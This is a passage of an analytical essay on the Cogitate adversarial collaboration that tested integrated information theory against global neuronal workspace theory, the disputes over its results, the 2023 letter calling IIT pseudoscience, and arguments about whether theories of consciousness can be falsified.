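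Pooling the two conditions left open whether the task had produced the connections with faces. The team therefore reanalysed the iEEG data for each condition separately, using the exploratory measure. Face-selective electrodes were connected to the inferior frontal gyrus and to early visual areas in both conditions, so the task is unlikely to fully explain the connections.

### The consortium's verdict

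Ferrante and colleagues decline to name a winner and ask readers to weigh the evidence. They describe their own standard as lenient, because a theory could avoid failing a prediction if any one of the tested features matched its proponents' expectations. IIT passed the maintenance test this way, even though information about orientation faded. The table lists the registered results separately from the exploratory ones.

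| Prediction | Theory | Registered results | Exploratory results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | GNWT (critical) | Prefrontal cortex carries category; orientation only in MEG, possibly through leakage | None that bear on it | Partly supported, with orientation inconclusive |
| Decoding | IIT (non-critical) | Posterior cortex carries both; prefrontal signals add nothing in iEEG or MEG | None that bear on it | Passed |
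| Maintenance | GNWT (critical) | No response at both appearance and disappearance at any of 655 electrodes; MEG inconclusive | One electrode, with earlier responses than predicted | Challenged |
| Maintenance | IIT (critical) | Lasting activity at 25 of 657 electrodes and lasting category information; orientation fades; MEG fits neither theory | Further iEEG checks confirm the lasting activity | Passed |
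| Synchrony | GNWT (critical) | No phase synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted window and frequency range | Connections by strength of activity, in the predicted window in iEEG | Not supported by the registered measure |
| Synchrony | IIT (critical) | No lasting phase synchrony within the posterior cortex | Brief connections only, from 12 electrodes in V1 and V2 | Not supported by either measure |

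Some of the failures also affect other theories. The missing prefrontal information about identity and orientation challenges higher-order theories that place the content of experience in the prefrontal cortex, but not those in which this region only makes a person conscious of content held at the back of the brain. The prediction of lasting synchrony is more specific to IIT, so its failure affects fewer other theories.

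Ferrante and colleagues call the lack of sustained synchrony within the posterior cortex "the most direct challenge" to IIT. According to the theory, the state of a network, including its connections, determines what a person experiences. The team accept that having few electrodes in V1 and V2 might explain the null result, but they consider theirs the best test of the prediction so far and urge IIT's proponents to pursue it. They add that it is still unexplained how the brain maintains information about orientation over time.

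They consider the most serious challenge to GNWT to be the absence of ignition when a picture vanishes, because the participant's experience plainly changes at that moment. They also ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, or only abstract content such as categories. If it broadcasts only abstract content, GNWT's proponents may have to redefine the prefrontal cortex's role. Proponents of both theories dispute parts of this interpretation.

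## How each side read the results

The proponents began to disagree about the results on the night they were announced. The project leaders presented the findings at New York University on 23 June 2023, during the 26th meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved*, a screen showed a chart with green and red marks for three "hurdles", which were decoding, timing and connectivity. IIT did better on orientation decoding and timing, and GNWT did better on connectivity. IIT finished with more green marks, and the audience responded as though it had won.

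Counting the predictions each theory got right was a poor way to summarise the experiment, because both sides had agreed that some predictions mattered more than others, and decoding was not critical for IIT. GNWT's lead on connectivity presumably came from the exploratory measure, since the registered one supported neither theory. The project leaders insisted that there was no winner.

The event also settled a bet. Twenty-five years earlier, Koch had wagered with Chalmers, who later helped to design the experiment, that scientists would by then have found the neural correlates of consciousness. Koch conceded on stage, though he called the experiment "a victory for science". Ferrante and colleagues did not set out to find the neural correlates, so their results do not back Koch's concession as directly as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, published when the *Nature* paper appeared,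 suggests.

Other researchers were divided. Olivia Carter, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, told Quanta Magazine that the two theories concern "totally different things", because IIT is about the content of experience and GNWT is more about working memory and attention. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University who works on another collaboration backed by the same funder, thought that the field would settle these basic disagreements through experiments of this kind. Ned Block, a philosopher who favours a rival theory centred on the back of the brain, pointed out that the findings did not specifically support IIT. Megan Peters, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, objected to press coverage that treated the experiment as a race between two theories. The magazine's reporter replied that the organisers had arranged the event to resemble one.

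The magazine's account of the predictions does not quite match the plan. It reported that IIT's proponents expected different patterns of conscious activity for different tasks, but both sides had predicted that conscious content would be present in their favoured region whatever the task.

When the team submitted the paper to *Nature*, it also posted a preprint, which said that the results "confirm some predictions" of both theories. After several rounds of peer review, the published abstract says that the results "align with" some predictions. The weaker wording fits the consortium's view that the successful predictions are not evidence for IIT or GNWT specifically.

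The proponents' explanations changed less. Kahneman had warned the project leaders that when people face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" and they become better at explaining it away. Dehaene joked on stage that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice. That night, Melanie Boly attributed the missing synchrony to limited sampling, and Dehaene said that people's minds had wandered from the pictures. Each side repeated its explanation in its comments in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. In September 2023, between the event and the paper, other researchers called IIT pseudoscience in an open letter.

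### The case for IIT

Boly, Koch and Tononi argue that two of IIT's three predictions held and that the third did not get a fair test. They conclude that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness, and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary.

The experiment could not establish that conclusion because the team recorded brain activity without interfering with it. The data can show which activity accompanies an experience but not whether the experience requires it. Dehaene makes this point about both theories. IIT's proponents predict that people would still experience faces if their prefrontal cortex were selectively inactivated, and an experiment that did this would test the prediction directly.

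The proponents list several decoding failures in the prefrontal cortex. Classifiers could not decode orientation there from iEEG or fMRI data. With fMRI, they could not tell letters from false fonts across the two task conditions. With iEEG, they could not tell faces from objects when the team first averaged several trials. The proponents leave out the successes, such as the 70 per cent accuracy on faces and objects in the main iEEG analysis.

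Decoding was also non-critical for IIT because its proponents themselves objected to the measure. A success can't be strong evidence for their theory if a failure would have been only weak evidence against it.

IIT's proponents have a better case on maintenance, because lasting activity was a critical prediction of the theory and the team found it at 25 posterior electrodes. Dehaene objects that any physiologist would have expected this, since neurons in visual areas still respond selectively to pictures during inattention or general anaesthesia. GNWT's proponents expect the same responses but regard them as unconscious processing. IIT still passed this test, but the objection makes the result less informative.

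The proponents also argue that the small number of electrodes that stayed active supports their theory, because it suggests that a local change in activity can change the content of experience without a brain-wide broadcast. But they had not predicted how many electrodes would stay active, so they could have claimed a large number as support too.

Their biggest difficulty with maintenance is that information about the face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still on the screen. They suggest that tiny eye movements caused this, since these seem to become more frequent about half a second after a picture appears. Each movement shifts the image on the retina, so different cells in V1 and V2 would represent the same face, and activity late in the trial would no longer match activity early on. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They would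 also need to explain why information about the identity of objects and letters lasted for a full second in recordings from the same region.

### Was the synchrony test fair?

All parties accept that the registered measure supported neither theory's prediction about synchrony. IIT's proponents dispute whether the data were good enough to count against the theory. Their first complaint is that only 12 iEEG electrodes lay in V1 and V2, which Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge as a possible reason for the null result. The registration's yellow category covered such cases, so this complaint is within the rules both sides accepted.

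The plan also allowed IIT to pass on MEG alone, which covers the whole visual cortex, but the Bayes factors for the MEG data favoured the absence of gamma synchrony. IIT's proponents reply that the team chose the MEG areas by their overall response to the pictures. That response probably mixes areas that became more active with areas that became less active, while the prediction concerned only activated areas. The consortium's published list of departures from the plan does not include this choice, so the complaint seems to be about the method and not about a breach of the plan. The choice still makes the MEG result weaker evidence against IIT.

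Their second complaint is that the team relaxed the rule for including iEEG electrodes in the synchrony analysis. The plan required a category-selective electrode's activity to stay above baseline in three separate time windows, but the team included electrodes that responded in any window. Boly, Koch and Tononi argue that this let in many areas unlikely to be part of the substrate of consciousness, and might explain why the synchrony was brief.

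The consortium lists this as a departure and gives the shortage of electrodes as the reason. Ferrante and colleagues add that they got similar results using only activated electrodes. That is weak reassurance, because so few electrodes would remain. The exploratory connectivity analysis with V1 and V2 used 30 face-selective electrodes from four patients. If these stayed active as often as the face-selective electrodes in the maintenance analysis (8 of 53), about four or five of the 30 would qualify.

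The two complaints are in tension, because keeping to the registered rule would have made the coverage even thinner. The proponents are right that iEEG could not test the prediction well, but this would have been true under either rule.

### Two ambiguities in the plan

The third complaint is about frequency. Boly, Koch and Tononi say they predicted synchrony in the gamma range, then suggest that they may have been wrong about the range. They point to the brief low-frequency synchrony that the team did find between specialised areas and V1/V2.

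It is unclear whether gamma was ever part of IIT's prediction. Chis-Ciure (2026) points out in *No Support Beyond Reach* that the final plan's table of pass and fail criteria does not restrict the prediction to gamma, and the detailed methods cover both low and high frequencies. Yet the *Nature* paper describes IIT as implying gamma-band connectivity, and so do IIT's proponents.

IIT's prediction fails in the existing data on either reading. The plan required synchrony from 0.3 seconds after the picture appeared until it vanished, but the low-frequency synchrony had ended by 0.75 seconds, too soon for the pictures shown for longer.

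The scope of IIT's original prediction matters more for the next experiment. Suppose researchers find lasting low-frequency synchrony in a study with many more electrodes. If the original prediction covered all frequencies, IIT's proponents would have been right from the start and the first experiment would have been too weak to show it. If it covered only gamma, they would have revised their theory after a failure, and the new result would support the revision. The registration doesn't settle which frequencies the prediction covered.

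The second ambiguity is whether synchrony was required for pictures shown for half a second, the shortest of the three durations. According to Chis-Ciure, the table of criteria requires it for all three, but the detailed plans for iEEG and MEG leave out the shortest. The team followed the detailed plans.

| Picture shown for | How long synchrony had to last, starting at 0.3 s | Would synchrony that stops by 0.75 s be enough? |
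|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.2 s | Possibly |
| 1.0 s | 0.7 s | No |
| 1.5 s | 1.2 s | No |

The team had a good reason to leave out the short pictures. For these, IIT's proponents expected lasting synchrony in the same window in which Dehaene expected a brief burst, so the timing cannot distinguish the two predictions. Including them might even have made IIT look better, because brief synchrony could have covered the whole time that the picture was on the screen. The omission did not cause IIT's failure, since its prediction had to hold for all three durations and failed for the two longer ones. But if IIT had succeeded on those two, its critics could have said that the team had not tested the registered prediction in full.

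### The case for GNWT

Dehaene considers the prefrontal response when a picture appears the main finding. This response, which he calls ignition, lasted about 0.2 seconds, differed between faces and objects, occurred for pictures irrelevant to the task, and did not depend on how long the picture was shown. He adds the exploratory finding that prefrontal areas became briefly connected to face- and object-selective areas at about the same time.

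In this experiment, the prefrontal cortex carried information about the category of pictures that people had no reason to report on. This is a success for GNWT, because earlier researchers had argued that frontal activity reflects introspection and action rather than perception.

Dehaene goes further and says that GNWT's proponents predicted these findings while IIT's did not. But IIT's proponents never ruled out such responses. They suggest that the prefrontal activity may reflect signals arriving from the posterior cortex, a general reaction to anything new, or some abstract aspect of seeing a face. The registered window for ignition was 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appears, but Dehaene now writes that ignition can begin at about 0.2 seconds.

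The consortium also found less prefrontal activity than the word "ignition" suggests. In a non-critical fMRI analysis, they looked for areas that respond to pictures whatever the task. They found small areas of increased activity in the prefrontal cortex, mainly in the middle and inferior frontal gyri, and widespread decreases. They call this a "localized spark" and regard it as a significant challenge to GNWT, but warn that the analysis is liberal because it can pick up unconscious processing that precedes the experience.

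Chis-Ciure summarises Dehaene as blaming the unfavourable results on electrode coverage and the coarseness of the signals. Dehaene's comment differs slightly, using coarseness to explain why orientation and identity were hard to decode from the prefrontal cortex. He argues that each content there corresponds to a pattern spread over millions of neurons, and that neurons with different preferences sit side by side, while in the posterior cortex similar neurons cluster together. An electrode that pools tens of thousands of neurons would average the prefrontal pattern away. He cites single-neuron recordings in which researchers did find detailed visual information in the prefrontal cortex.

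This is a reasonable explanation for the missing orientation and identity information, and the experiment cannot rule it out because it included no single-neuron recordings. But Dehaene had predicted that these instruments could decode orientation, and both sides had agreed before data collection that this combination of methods was the most conclusive available. The argument cannot explain the missing response when a picture vanished, because detecting a burst of activity doesn't require reading its content, and the same electrodes recorded strong bursts when the pictures appeared.

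Dehaene has a separate explanation for the missing response. He thinks that people briefly became aware of each picture and then turned their thoughts to something else before it vanished. The disappearance was always irrelevant and uninformative, so they may never have consciously noticed it. He says it would be surprising if anyone had kept thinking about every picture for its full duration in such a long experiment. He also doubts whether people were ever aware of orientation.

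The consortium's main reply was that it found responses to the disappearance in visual areas. This does not answer the explanation, because visual areas would respond even if the person did not notice the disappearance. The consortium also replied that the blank screen clearly changes what the person sees. This is more relevant, because under GNWT the workspace should register that change.

There is little evidence about what people experienced. The surprise memory test suggests that they saw the irrelevant pictures, but it cannot show for how long. According to Chis-Ciure, all parties had agreed beforehand to assume that people experienced each picture for its full duration. That assumption may be false, but Dehaene's own prediction depended on it, and he is withdrawing it after that prediction failed.

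If participants did not experience the picture for as long as it was on the screen, the results would also support IIT much less, because posterior activity that lasted as long as the picture would have tracked what was on the screen, not what the person was experiencing. IIT's proponents could say that orientation information faded because people stopped noticing which way the face was turned. Both sides' readings therefore depend on what participants experienced while the picture was shown, which nobody measured.

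Dehaene proposes measuring this through quantified introspection, in which participants estimate the timing of their own experience. Alex Lepauvre, who carried out many of the iEEG analyses, took up this method in his 2025 doctoral thesis. Dehaene also suggests making the disappearance more interesting, for instance by having an object move behind a screen. His explanation seems to imply that a response to the disappearance should be more common for pictures shown for only half a second, which leaves little time for the mind to wander, than for pictures shown for longer. Researchers could check this in the existing data.

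Dehaene also complains that the experiment gave IIT an easier test because it left out phi and the rest of the theory's mathematics. He is right, and the consortium had said that it would test only the implementations, but the experiment did not directly test GNWT's core either. Chis-Ciure notes that Dehaene treats IIT's core as something the experiment could not test, yet reads the prefrontal results as confirming the workspace account. Similarly, IIT's proponents treat success in the posterior cortex as support for their overall claim but attribute the failure on synchrony to the electrodes.

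### Departures that affected the verdict

The consortium lists eight departures from the registered plan and another six small departures or inconsistencies found during peer review. Most are minor, such as a wrong count of participants, but five could affect how readers interpret the results.

| Departure | The team's reason | Results affected |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted electrodes to the synchrony analysis without requiring lasting activity | Too few electrodes in the relevant areas | IIT's failure on synchrony |
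| Added a connectivity measure based on the strength of activity | The registered phase measure found no connectivity | GNWT's favourable connectivity results |
| Compared all pairs of trials when testing whether information lasted, instead of splitting the trials into two sets | Splitting halves the data available for some comparisons | IIT's pass on lasting information |
| Pooled relevant and irrelevant pictures in the fMRI connectivity analysis, and changed the statistical correction | More statistical power | Connections that both sides can claim |
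| Kept three iEEG patients who fell short of the performance limits | Fewer patients than planned | All iEEG results |

Each side is selective about these. Boly, Koch and Tononi object to the first, which may have hurt their case. Dehaene cites the connectivity results from the second, which helped his.

Neither side mentions the change to the information test. The registered method split the trials to guard against slowly drifting noise, which could make brain activity at one moment resemble activity at the next and so be mistaken for lasting information. Any bias from the change would probably have favoured IIT. The effect on the overall verdict is likely to be small, because the team also found lasting activity at individual electrodes, in an analysis the change did not affect.

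The choice of brain regions was another source of flexibility. The consortium compiled a list in 2021 but found it too coarse while trying out the analysis, so it asked the proponents for more detailed lists. The proponents supplied these in December 2021, and the consortium approved the final version in June 2022. By then, it had seen initial results from the data set aside for settling the methods, but not from the data reserved for the final test. The consortium says the proponents' final regions matched the original list, which suggests that nobody adjusted them to fit the results.

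### What outsiders can check

Other researchers can investigate some of these disputes because the team released the full dataset. ARC-COGITATE's *Publications* lists detailed descriptions of the iEEG recordings, published in 2025, and of the fMRI and MEG recordings, published in 2026. Another group could apply the registered rule for choosing electrodes, define the MEG areas by gamma activity, or split the trials as originally planned. But reanalysis cannot add electrodes in V1 and V2 or determine when a participant stopped thinking about a picture.

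Independent commentators have so far given little support to either side's account. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* agrees with the consortium on the missing prefrontal response. Chis-Ciure cites a 2024 paper by Fazekas and colleagues, who argue that the proponents blamed their measurements for the failed predictions to protect their central claims.

Chis-Ciure does not say who is right about synchrony. If the consortium's reading of the data holds, he writes, the result counts against IIT's proposal about connections within the posterior cortex, but not against the theory's mathematical core. If IIT's proponents are right about the data, the experiment did not test even that proposal. He promotes in the paper an index he helped develop for recording in advance what each result would count against, so he has some interest in showing that this registration left gaps. But the two gaps he identifies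 are specific enough to check against the public document.

More analysis of the same recordings is unlikely to settle the dispute over synchrony, because the patients had too few electrodes. IIT's proponents are looking instead to a separate collaboration that repeats the experiment in monkeys, with many electrodes and recordings from single neurons.

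## The 2023 letter against integrated information theory

Critics who signed an open letter in September 2023 argued that the experiment had not tested IIT's central claims, so better recordings would not satisfy them. They also called the theory pseudoscience.

### What the signatories objected to

The dispute began when Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist at Sungkyunkwan University who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the consortium's paper for *Nature* in July 2023. The New York Times reports that he thought the team had not carefully specified where in the brain it would test each prediction. He posted his review online in August and then helped write the letter. His complaint has some basis, because the team settled its final list of regions late, though still before the decisive analysis.

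Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that the letter appeared on PsyArXiv, a preprint repository, on 15 September with 124 signatures. In IAI TV's *No theory of consciousness is scientific*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel lists some of the best-known signatories, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, and Bernard Baars, whose idea of a global workspace is the basis of GNWT. Some signatories therefore had rival theories to defend, but readers can assess their main objections without trusting their motives.

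Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* explains that the signatories were reacting to the publicity that followed Koch's lost bet. Journalists had presented IIT as a leading theory that an experiment had tested. The signatories replied that the experiment had tested only side claims, not the theory's fundamental ideas.

The signatories also worried about what would happen if the public accepted IIT. If any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes their warning that acceptance would affect the treatment of coma patients and debates over AI regulation, stem cells, animal testing and abortion. These consequences are a reason to check the theory carefully, but not evidence that it is false.

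The signatories called the theory "pseudoscience" because, in their view, nobody could test it as a whole, yet the press was reporting that it had been tested. They said that researchers have a duty to protect the public from "scientific misinformation".

Many researchers who doubted IIT still disliked the letter. Chalmers compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", in a post that ScienceAlert reproduces. Hoel called the signatories irresponsible and feared another "consciousness winter", a return to the decades when scientists could not respectably discuss the subject. In the Medical Xpress essay, another critic of IIT wrote that it was undoubtedly a "leading theory". That is true if "leading" means that many researchers study it, but newspaper readers may well have thought it meant that the evidence favoured IIT.

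### The fuller argument of 2025

In March 2025, the critics, who call themselves IIT-Concerned, published a longer case, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, in *Nature Neuroscience*. They kept the main charge but gave more of the reasoning behind it.

The argument starts from the gap between IIT's core and its implementation. Nobody has calculated phi for the back or the front of the brain, so the successful predictions about the back of the brain support the core only to the extent that proponents are right about where phi is highest.

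The critics similarly object that the measures usually used in other evidence for IIT are not phi. The best known is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how complex the brain's electrical response is when researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse. The index tends to be high in people who are awake and low in deep sleep or under many anaesthetics. Boly (2026) writes in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* that the index is moving toward clinical use.

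IIT's ideas about integration inspired the index, but a doctor can use it without accepting that phi exists, let alone that it is identical to experience. A GNWT proponent could also expect a widespread, complex response in a brain that can broadcast information and a weaker one in a brain that cannot. The index may therefore be an excellent test of whether a patient is conscious and still provide little evidence about which theory is right.

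The critics conclude from these points that IIT is unscientific because its core claims cannot be tested. That goes further than the consortium, which said only that the cores are hard to test directly. The critics' best support for the stronger claim is that researchers cannot calculate phi for the brain of a person who can report what she sees. They can calculate it for a pair of on-off units, but they have no way to find out whether the pair experiences anything.

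### The proponents' reply

Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the 2023 letter "had much fervor and little fact" and described the new commentary as an attempt at damage control. Tononi and Boly (2025) explain the case behind these remarks at greater length in *Integrated Information Theory*, an overview from the same year.

They argue that IIT is testable because they define its terms operationally. A unit's cause-effect power, for example, is defined by what would happen if somebody manipulated it and observed the result. They accept that nobody can observe another person's experience, only infer it. They therefore propose to validate the theory first in humans, who know that they are conscious, and then extend it to cases without reliable reports, such as infants, unresponsive patients, other species and machines.

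For validation, IIT's proponents point to facts they think the theory explains: consciousness depends on some parts of the brain and not others, disappears in dreamless sleep, and returns in dreams. They also use the theory to explain why experiences feel the way they do. For instance, they argue that space feels extended because the brain areas responsible have a particular anatomical organisation, which leads to predictions about that anatomy. Most competing theories focus on when a person becomes conscious of something and offer little explanation of why the experience feels as it does.

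Other theories can explain many of the same facts as IIT, which weakens the case for IIT. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, made this objection years before the joint experiment. He invented a deliberately trivial theory of consciousness and argued that it explained the evidence as well as IIT did. IIT's account of why space feels extended is harder to copy, so a successful prediction from that account would be better evidence for the theory's core than another finding that the back of the brain matters for consciousness.

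### Replies from outside

Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assess the charge and try to draw useful lessons from the clash in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, published in the same journal. Neither belongs to the group that developed IIT. Gomez-Marin had already set out his case at length in *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* (2023), a commentary published two months after the letter.

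He thinks the critics are wrong to conclude that IIT is pseudoscience because it cannot be falsified as a whole. He argues that scientists rarely refute a theory with a single result, and that IIT's proponents publicly committed to predictions that could fail, which pseudoscientists avoid doing. In his view, critics who dismiss those predictions as trivial after seeing the results are changing the standards after the test.

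The point about timing is fair, since the team's plan had been public since 2021. But the critics had never agreed to that plan, and an adversarial collaboration binds only its participants, so they were free to object at any time. A prediction can also be unrelated to a theory's core even if no one notices until after the experiment.

Gomez-Marin also argues that IIT is unusual in having axioms, a mathematical formalism and counterintuitive predictions, such as vivid consciousness with minimal neural activity. This prediction is the best answer to the claim that the core is untestable. If people reliably described vivid experiences while their cortex was almost silent, theories that require a burst of activity would have difficulty explaining it, while IIT's proponents could say that what matters is how neurons are able to affect one another, even when few are firing. Researchers would still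 need an auxiliary assumption to identify "almost silent" in a real brain, but the prediction would expose IIT to a risk that its rivals do not share.

He suspects that the real disagreement is about metaphysics. Many neuroscientists assume that everything, including consciousness, is physical in the ordinary sense, and they dislike panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of nature. An essay in Nautilus, whose author has argued against panpsychism, argues that IIT implies a version of panpsychism but is not equivalent to it, and that a theory with strange or untestable consequences can still be scientific if other parts of it are testable.

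IIT's version is also narrower than the talk of conscious plants suggests. Tononi and Boly hold that tables, apples and planets probably do not exist for themselves in the way a conscious being does. They compare tiny systems with some phi to "ontological dust" and say these systems would not be conscious in any meaningful sense.

Ruan and Li (2024) criticise the theory in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, but less harshly than the letter does. They think its mathematics describes autonomous or sufficiently complex systems, and that proponents go wrong when they claim it describes consciousness. They think this gap leads to many of the objections but is "far from being 'pseudoscience'".

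The label "pseudoscience" seems wrong to me too, because IIT's proponents registered a critical prediction about synchrony, it failed, and the failure is public. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the result did not test the theory's core.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

Part of the critics' case rests on a 2019 argument by Adrien Doerig, a co-author of the 2025 commentary, and his colleagues. They argued that anyone can "unfold" a recurrent network, one whose connections form loops, into a feedforward network that behaves in the same way. Under IIT, the recurrent network can have a high phi, while the feedforward network always has a phi of zero.

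In a small example, the two units that copy each other with 75 per cent reliability, A and B, both start on. A lamp attached to A is lit whenever A is on, and we treat it as the network's only report.

A twin without loops has a starting row of two units, both on, followed by three more rows of two. In each of these three rows, the first unit copies the second unit of the row above and the second unit copies the first, again with 75 per cent reliability. The lamp is connected to the first unit of row one at step one, to the first unit of row two at step two, and so on. Signals travel only down the rows.

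| | Copying pair | Feedforward twin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lamp is lit at step 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At step 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| At step 3 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Phi | 0.658 | 0 |

The chance at step 2 is 0.625 because the lamp is lit if both copies are correct (0.75 × 0.75) or both are wrong (0.25 × 0.25). Every sequence of flashes over the three steps is just as likely in one network as in the other, so no amount of watching the lamp would tell them apart. The twin needs eight units to do for three steps what two units can do indefinitely. A feedforward twin of a brain would be enormous, but its size does not affect the argument.

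An observer who sees only the lamp must draw the same conclusion about both networks. According to IIT, the pair has an experience and the twin has none, so either conclusion contradicts IIT about one of them.

### Kleiner and Hoel's argument

Kleiner and Hoel's *Falsification and consciousness* (2021) generalises this to almost any theory that uses internal measurements to predict experience. Johannes Kleiner is a mathematical philosopher, and Hoel is the researcher who criticised the letter.

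They divide the data from an experiment, *o*, into two parts. One part is internal, such as a brain scan, and the theory uses it to predict an experience, or a range of possible experiences, written pred(*o*). The other part is the report, or anything that stands in for one, and the experimenter uses it to infer the experience that the subject actually had, written inf(*o*). The theory is falsified when the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones:

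inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

A mismatch alone does not show whether the theory is wrong or the experimenter misread the report. Dehaene offered the second explanation when he suggested that people's minds had wandered before the pictures vanished. The joint experiment was open to this objection because the researchers inferred what people experienced from the pictures on the screen, which Kleiner and Hoel count as assumed report.

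They then suppose that internal data and reports are independent, meaning that a system's insides could differ while its reports stayed the same. They also assume that the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, since a theory that predicted the same thing for everything would be empty. For any report, there would then be two possible systems that both give it but for which the theory predicts incompatible experiences. The experience inferred from the report is the same for both systems, so it must conflict with at least one prediction.

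The same construction works for every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. A matching report from one system cannot confirm the theory in general, because a second system with the same report would contradict it.

Their examples go beyond unfolding. Both feedforward and recurrent networks can approximate any function, and a universal computer could in principle reproduce a brain's responses with a completely different internal organisation. IIT's proponents accept such cases, and two of them, Albantakis and Tononi, published a proof in 2019 that systems with different cause-effect structures can have identical inputs and outputs.

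### Does the argument reach GNWT?

It does if GNWT is a claim about what happens inside a brain. A system could produce a person's reports without ignition or a prefrontal cortex and, in principle, without broadcasting anything, for instance by looking up each answer in an enormous table. Someone who infers consciousness from reports alone would have to count that system as conscious, but GNWT's proponents would not.

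A supporter of the theory could try to avoid this problem by defining consciousness as whatever information is available for report. Kleiner and Hoel suggest that some versions of global workspace theory do this, along with Dennett's proposal that consciousness is a kind of "fame in the brain". They prove that such a theory has the opposite problem. If the report fixes the data on which the theory bases its prediction, the prediction and the report cannot vary independently in any conceivable experiment, so the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify.

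The version of GNWT that Dehaene registered does not have the second problem. He predicted a prefrontal response when a picture vanishes, and the team found none, so the prediction did not follow automatically from what people could report. The theory is still open to the first problem, as IIT is.

### Answers to the argument

Tononi and Boly accept that present-day computers would experience nothing even if they did everything people do, which they call "doing without being". On this view, the feedforward twin gives misleading reports, and its behaviour is no reason to doubt a theory that researchers have validated in people.

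Kleiner and Hoel consider and reject a similar answer, that researchers should trust reports only from humans. They argue that this would make the behaviour of every other creature worthless as evidence. If an animal behaved as though it were in pain, its behaviour could not count against a theory that implied it felt nothing. They add that independence probably holds within human brains too, since researchers can alter brain activity with magnetic pulses, possibly without changing a person's reports. This is the least secure part of the argument, because their theorem needs such variation for every report and they give no worked example.

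Instead of trusting all reports equally or trusting only human ones, an experimenter could give a report more weight the more its source resembles a human, so that an octopus's reports count for something and a look-up table's for almost nothing. Inferences would then depend partly on a system's internal workings, and neither of the two theorems covers partial dependence. But the experimenter would have to choose which resemblance matters. IIT's proponents would look for similar causal wiring and GNWT's proponents for similar broadcasting, and each group's choice would favour its own theory.

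Kleiner and Hoel also discuss the reply that a theory can earn support from how well it fits the structure of experience, without relying on reports. They answer that this would work only if the theory followed uniquely from experience, and that IIT's postulates do not follow uniquely from its axioms. They also reject the defence, drawn from Lakatos, of protecting a theory's core while revising its outer assumptions, because a new counterexample would be available after every revision.

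They deny that the argument would undermine other sciences. A physicist testing a theory of temperature can measure the motion of molecules and separately read a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. In consciousness research, the brain scan and the button press both come from the same physical system, and no instrument responds to the experience directly.

### Objections to IIT and objections to every theory

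Some of the criticism does apply only to IIT. Only IIT makes consciousness depend on a quantity, phi, that nobody can compute for a brain, and only IIT implies that two systems performing the same computation may differ completely in what they experience. *The integrated information theory of consciousness: A case of mistaken identity* (2021) disputes IIT's identification of consciousness with phi, arguing that phi measures how effectively a network transfers information globally. GNWT doesn't use phi, but its proponents face the related question of whether broadcasting is the same thing as experience or only makes content available for use.

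Counterintuitive predictions, such as a high phi for simple grids of units, are also particular to IIT. Kleiner and Hoel think these predictions prove little, because a prediction that nobody can compare with an independent inference is neither confirmed nor refuted by sounding absurd. IIT looks stranger than its rivals partly because its mathematics applies to any system, so critics can work out what it implies about grids and photodiodes, while supporters of a less exact theory can avoid the question.

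The letter's main complaint about the joint experiment applies to both theories. GNWT's proponents needed assumptions about brain areas and timing, just as IIT's did. Joel Snyder, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas who stood by the letter, told The New York Times that other theories could have generated the predictions each side made. If this means the experiment did not test IIT, then it did not test GNWT either.

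The letter's critics could have made this point more strongly. Its signatories included supporters of theories that also depend on indirect measurements, and Kleiner and Hoel blame the field's reliance on reports rather than any single theory. Hoel's *No theory of consciousness is scientific* applies the signatories' standard to every theory.

In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, Birch offers a reason why critics singled out IIT. He describes theories such as GNWT as part of a materialist project that aims to dissolve the "hard problem", the question of why brain activity is accompanied by experience at all. IIT has very different aims. Scientists who share the materialist assumptions may notice the untested step in IIT more readily than the one in GNWT.

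The formal argument is a smaller problem for experiments on people than for conclusions about anything else. All 256 participants in the joint experiment were human, and it included no feedforward systems that behaved the same way as they did. Its results can show that one proposal about the human brain is better than another, but they cannot by themselves settle whether a computer that gives the same answers as a person is conscious. IIT's proponents say it is not, and someone who thinks broadcasting is enough could say it is, even if both accept every result from humans.

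## Other joint tests of consciousness theories, 2020 to 2026

The first joint experiment tested predictions that theories other than IIT and GNWT could also have made. A second collaboration, INTREPID, is testing IIT's more distinctive claim about why space feels extended against two theories from a different tradition. INTREPID is one of five projects that the Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded to test theories of consciousness (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, 2025). Cogitate, which ran the first experiment, has run a second. By October 2026, Cogitate and INTREPID had published several detailed plans but few results beyond those of the first experiment.

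### The three theories in INTREPID

INTREPID began in late 2020, when the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz hosted two online workshops. Pennartz speaks for a theory called neurorepresentationalism, Karl Friston for active inference, and Giulio Tononi for IIT. The group designed its experiments together and registered the designs along with each side's predictions.

Neurorepresentationalism and active inference both belong to predictive processing, which holds that the brain uses an internal model of the world to predict sensory input and revises the model when a prediction is wrong. The two theories differ on what else consciousness needs.

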